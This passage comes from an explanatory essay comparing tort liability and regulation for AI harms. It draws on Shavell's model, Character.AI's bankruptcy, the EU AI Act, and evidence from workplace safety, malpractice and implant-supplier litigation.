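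In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. Ideally, the least dangerous company would spend about $69 on care and the most dangerous about $92. If the regulator has to act alone, its best standard is $86.12. What happens when liability is available too depends on how strong the threat of a lawsuit is:

| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better method by itself | Best standard alongside liability | Companies the standard affects |
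|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All of them |

If the chance of a lawsuit is 90%, the regulator can lower its standard to $70 because most companies will spend more than that anyway. If the chance is 50% and a company has only $60,000 to lose, liability alone would not lead any company to spend more than about $80, so it adds nothing to regulation. Between these extremes, the cheapest arrangement is a fairly low standard for everyone, plus liability to make the more dangerous companies exceed it. Shavell points out that the law often works this way, since a company that has met a safety regulation can usually still be sued.

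The model has limits that matter for AI. It counts only the costs of care and harm, so it leaves out the benefit of compensating people who are injured. In the bottom row of the table, an injured person would still prefer to have a claim. The model also assumes that companies pay for any harm they cause, as they do under strict liability. Under negligence, a court has to decide how much care was enough, and it may know less about that than a regulator does.

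Companies in the basic model also know how dangerous they are, which is doubtful for an AI developer. Shavell adds a version in which the regulator knows part of the risk and the companies can only guess at it. If their guess is right, the best standard alongside liability is still $70 (for companies with $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit). If the danger is greater than they think, the best standard rises to $81. If the danger is smaller than they think, the regulator should set no standard, because the companies are already too careful. A government that had tested several developers' models, or read all their incident reports, might well know something that each developer didn't.

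### When a company can't pay

Suppose a $5 million precaution would cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth $10 million to society (1% × $1 billion), so a developer should buy it. But a developer with only $100 million in assets can't lose more than that. Under strict liability, the precaution is worth just $1 million to that developer (1% × $100 million), so it does better financially by skipping the precaution.

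Negligence gives the developer a somewhat stronger reason to be careful. A company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution would remove the developer's entire expected liability of $2 million (2% × $100 million). That is still less than the $5 million the precaution costs. To save money by taking the precaution, the developer would need to own more than $250 million under negligence, or more than $500 million under strict liability. Both figures would double if the victims were only 50% likely to sue.

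Larger damages or fines can't solve this problem, because the developer doesn't have the money to pay them. A regulator could instead bar the developer from releasing its model without the precaution.

Compulsory insurance is another possibility. An insurer that covered the full $1 billion would expect to pay out $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it, so it could offer a discount of up to $10 million to a developer that spent the $5 million. But this would work only if insurers could check that the precaution was in place and were willing to sell the insurance. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies.

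### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, nine months after it settled with Megan Garcia. Lawsuits were only part of the reason. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs for its failure.

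Character.AI held an auction at the start of December and named two winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for some of the company's legal claims and a licence to some of its technology. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

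Anyone still suing Character.AI would have to share that money with its other creditors, after the lawyers and any secured lenders were paid. If a jury valued a family's loss at $20 million and ordinary creditors received ten cents on the dollar, the family would get $2 million, plus whatever the company's insurance paid. The buyers may owe nothing for what happened before the sale, because the company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as bankruptcy law allows (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026).

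Character.AI had access to far more money two years earlier, when Google agreed to its $2.7 billion licensing deal. Much of that reportedly went to buying out investors. Shavell's model treats a company's assets as fixed, but owners can take money out long before an injured person gets to court. But Garcia had also sued Google, which could pay.

The bankruptcy shows that a right to damages can lose most of its value while people are still waiting to use it. None of this proves that Character.AI was careless because it had little to lose, since its managers may have failed to see the danger.

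Government officials can do more at this stage. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, reports that the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia have intervened in the bankruptcy. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had any right to the data. The company says that the accounts of users under 18 will not go to the buyer. But officials who intervene during a bankruptcy are also acting late. A rule requiring the company to test its chatbot before release would have applied while the company still had money for the tests.

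### Sarel on the EU's mixture

Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, applies Shavell's factors to chatbots. His main example is a lawyer called Jack, who asks ChatGPT about the law on stolen goods, a subject he doesn't know well. Jack puts ChatGPT's wrong answer into a court document, and his client suffers.

Sarel thinks three of the four factors tend to favour liability. Developers know their systems better than officials do. Regulation would be expensive, partly because a developer can move its servers to another country. The harm to Jack's client is small enough for a developer to pay, though misinformation that reached the general public could do much more damage. The fourth factor, the chance that a developer escapes a lawsuit, favours regulation, since bad information can harm many people a little, and the model may have changed by the time anyone sues.

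Three years later, the case for relying on liability looks weaker. Jack's client is a mild example compared with a system that can break into other companies' computers, and Character.AI's creditors have learned that an AI company can run out of money. Moving the servers wouldn't help a developer much either, because the AI Act covers systems sold in the EU wherever they run. Sarel is still right that regulators struggle to keep up with developers.

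Sarel also criticises the way the EU sorts risks. An economist would first ask whether the people in danger could protect themselves by bargaining. Jack has a contract with OpenAI and his client has a contract with Jack, so both could take the risk into account when agreeing a price, but a stranger could not. Sarel complains that the tiers depend only on the size of the risk, regardless of this difference. But many of the high-risk uses in Annex III affect people who had no say in the choice of software, such as job applicants and benefit claimants. The tiers fit his test better than he allows, although the test isn't written into them.

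He also worries about tying liability to regulation. If a company is liable only when it breaks a rule, it has no reason to do more than the rule requires, even when doing more would cost little. If breaking a rule automatically makes the company liable, it may comply even when compliance costs more than the harm prevented. Having both systems could also make the regulator lazy, because it might assume lawsuits already keep companies careful.

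Sarel was writing mainly about the now-withdrawn AI Liability Directive, but a similar link survives in the new Product Liability Directive, under which a product that breaks mandatory safety rules is presumed defective. Meeting the rules doesn't prove that a product is safe, so a company still has a reason to go beyond them. Sarel's concern about excessive compliance applies more strongly, because a provider may pay for a precaution of little value if leaving it out would give every injured customer the benefit of that presumption.

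### Workplace deaths in Britain

The EU's high-risk duties haven't taken effect and most of the chatbot lawsuits are undecided, so the best evidence of what these approaches achieve comes from older industries.

Britain's statutory duty on employers has the longest record. In 1974, when Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act, 651 employees died in accidents at work in Great Britain. In the year to March 2025, the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, counted 124 deaths among employees and self-employed people, in a workforce that had grown by millions.

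It is hard to say how much of the fall the Act caused. Britain lost most of its coal mines and much of its heavy industry after 1974, and a shift away from dangerous jobs lowers the overall death rate even if no workplace becomes safer. If half of a country's workers have dangerous jobs, with 5 deaths a year per 100,000 workers, and the other half work in offices, with 1 death per 100,000, the overall rate is 3. If the share in dangerous jobs drops to a tenth, the rate falls to 1.4. Deaths had also been falling before the Act, and emergency medicine has improved since.

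Liability was changing at about the same time. Most British employers have had to carry insurance against injured workers' claims since 1972, so the record reflects both the statutory duty and the threat of lawsuits. The Act also covered the whole country at once, so there is no region without it for comparison.

A California study avoids most of these problems. The state's safety agency had randomly chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26% more.

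This is good evidence that a regulator can prevent harm, but it applies only partly to AI. A safety inspector can see that a machine guard is missing, while no test is as reliable for predicting whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice. The benefit also came from visits by officials, whereas under the EU Act most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves and many may never be inspected.

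Even the British figures exist only because employers have to report deaths, and a death from a fall is easy to recognise. Slow harm is harder to count. The Health and Safety Executive estimates that past exposure to dust and fumes at work still causes more than 10,000 deaths from lung disease a year, which the accident figures leave out. AI statistics could likewise leave out the harm to someone who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot.

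### Malpractice law and the quality of care

Research on doctors tests whether the threat of a negligence claim makes people more careful. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena compared American states with different malpractice laws. Some states had switched from judging doctors by local custom to a national standard, which raised the standard for doctors in places where care had been poor. Other states kept their standard but capped the damages patients could win for pain and suffering.

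Frakes and Jena used hospital records to compare the quality of treatment before and after these changes. They found some evidence that care improved where the law began to require more of doctors, but care didn't get noticeably worse where the law began to require less or where states capped damages.

Another study suggests that doctors respond to the threat of lawsuits partly by giving treatment that doesn't help patients. Active-duty American soldiers can't sue over careless treatment in military hospitals, but their families can sue over their own care. Frakes and Jonathan Gruber reported in 2019 that soldiers' inability to sue reduced spending on their inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to them.

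For AI, the first study suggests that it may matter more for courts to say clearly what careful developers do than to award larger sums. But doctors are only loosely comparable to AI developers. Insurance pays most malpractice claims, and a doctor's premium often depends little on her own record, so a cap on damages may barely affect her, while it would affect a developer that pays its own damages. Doctors also meet their patients, and most would try to treat them well even without the threat of a lawsuit.

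The military study suggests that Ramakrishnan's worry about chatbots refusing medical questions could apply to negligence as well as to strict liability.

### Companies that stopped supplying implant makers

Liability can also discourage useful products. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies what happened after Vitek, whose jaw implants had failed, went bankrupt in 1990 and its patients sued its supplier, DuPont. Problems with silicone breast implants led to a similar wave of lawsuits against silicone suppliers. Suppliers of plastics and silicone became nervous about selling to implant makers, and many stopped.

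Galasso and Luo collected American medical-device patents that inventors applied for between 1985 and 1995, and used software to search the text for those about implants. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the products themselves had failed. They compared patents for the remaining implants, such as heart valves and artificial joints, with those for other medical devices, before and after 1990.

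Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the rest. The two groups had followed similar trends until 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew. American firms' patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily, so the decline probably wasn't due to patients losing interest in implants. The suppliers' own patenting didn't fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

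Patenting gradually recovered four to five years after Congress protected the suppliers in 1998. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They didn't subtract the value of any injuries avoided, so the figure doesn't show that the lawsuits did more harm than good.

They mention AI as a field where the same thing could happen, and the resemblance is close. A developer sells one general model to customers in many industries. If health apps account for 1% of its revenue but most of its legal risk, it may ban them. The risk of a ban is greatest when many of its customers are small firms that would go bankrupt after a serious accident, leaving the developer as the only defendant with money.

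But a developer usually has more control over its model than DuPont had over the Teflon in somebody else's implant, and protecting developers as Congress protected DuPont would remove a reason to use that control. A health app that lost its supplier could also keep running by downloading an open model, but an injured patient might be worse off if that model's developer were in a country where it would be hard to sue.

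DuPont won on appeal six years after Vitek's bankruptcy. Uncertainty and the cost of defending lawsuits seem to have driven suppliers away more than court-ordered damages did. An early, clear ruling on when a developer is responsible for a customer's product might therefore prevent much of the problem without giving anyone immunity.

Liability doesn't always reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo mention earlier findings that American companies with higher liability costs spent more on research, partly because safer designs became more valuable. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of lawsuits over medical devices, they found a decline in one measure of innovation that didn't spread to other types of device. Companies kept patenting as before, and the lawsuits appeared to push them towards safer designs.

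### The council's chatbot under both approaches

The table below adds some other problems the council's chatbot could cause, besides those of the two residents. It applies English negligence law and the EU's tiers, on the assumption that the high-risk duties have already begun.

| Harm | Negligence | Tiers, if the chatbot is high-risk | Tiers, if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insulin answer makes a woman ill | Catches it late | May catch it early, as foreseeable misuse | Miss it |
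| A man loses his housing support | May catch it late, if he finds out | May catch it early, through the accuracy rules | Miss it |
| 3,000 residents each lose £40 because of an out-of-date page | Misses it in practice | May catch it late, through monitoring | Miss it |
| People who write in imperfect English get worse answers | Usually misses it | May catch it early, through checks for bias | Miss it |
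| Residents think they are talking to an official | Misses it unless it leads to another harm | Catch it early | Catch it early |
| A tester sees the insulin answer before anyone follows it | Gives nobody a claim | Require the integrator to deal with it | Contain no specific duty to fix it |

Negligence law works best for the insulin answer. The woman knows she is ill, has a transcript and has lost enough to make suing worthwhile. Whether the threat of her lawsuit would have protected her depends on who considered it. Suppose a £20,000 filter would cut the chance of a £2 million injury from 2% to 0.5%, reducing the expected harm by £30,000. An integrator that owns only £500,000 would expect to pay only £10,000 in damages without the filter, so it won't buy one. The council can pay £2 million, and would have to if a court found it careless, so it has good reason to require the filter in its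 contract, provided somebody there thinks to ask for it.

The housing answer shows where lawsuits fail. The man believes he has no claim, so he has no reason to consult a lawyer. The 3,000 residents who lose £40 each have lost £120,000 between them, but hardly anyone would sue for £40. The people with imperfect English can't see the answers that others receive. In each case, only someone who looks at many conversations at once is likely to notice the problem. The high-risk rules require the integrator to monitor how its system performs.

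All of this depends on the chatbot being high-risk, which is uncertain, and on the integrator doing its checks properly. The high-risk duties may also come late. If the chatbot went on the market in 2026, the woman could have sued, won and collected her damages before those duties applied to it in August 2030.

Neither version of the tiers provides compensation. If monitoring revealed that the chatbot had been giving wrong answers about housing for a year, the integrator would have to correct it and tell the council, but the Act doesn't expressly require the integrator or the council to contact residents who had already believed those answers.
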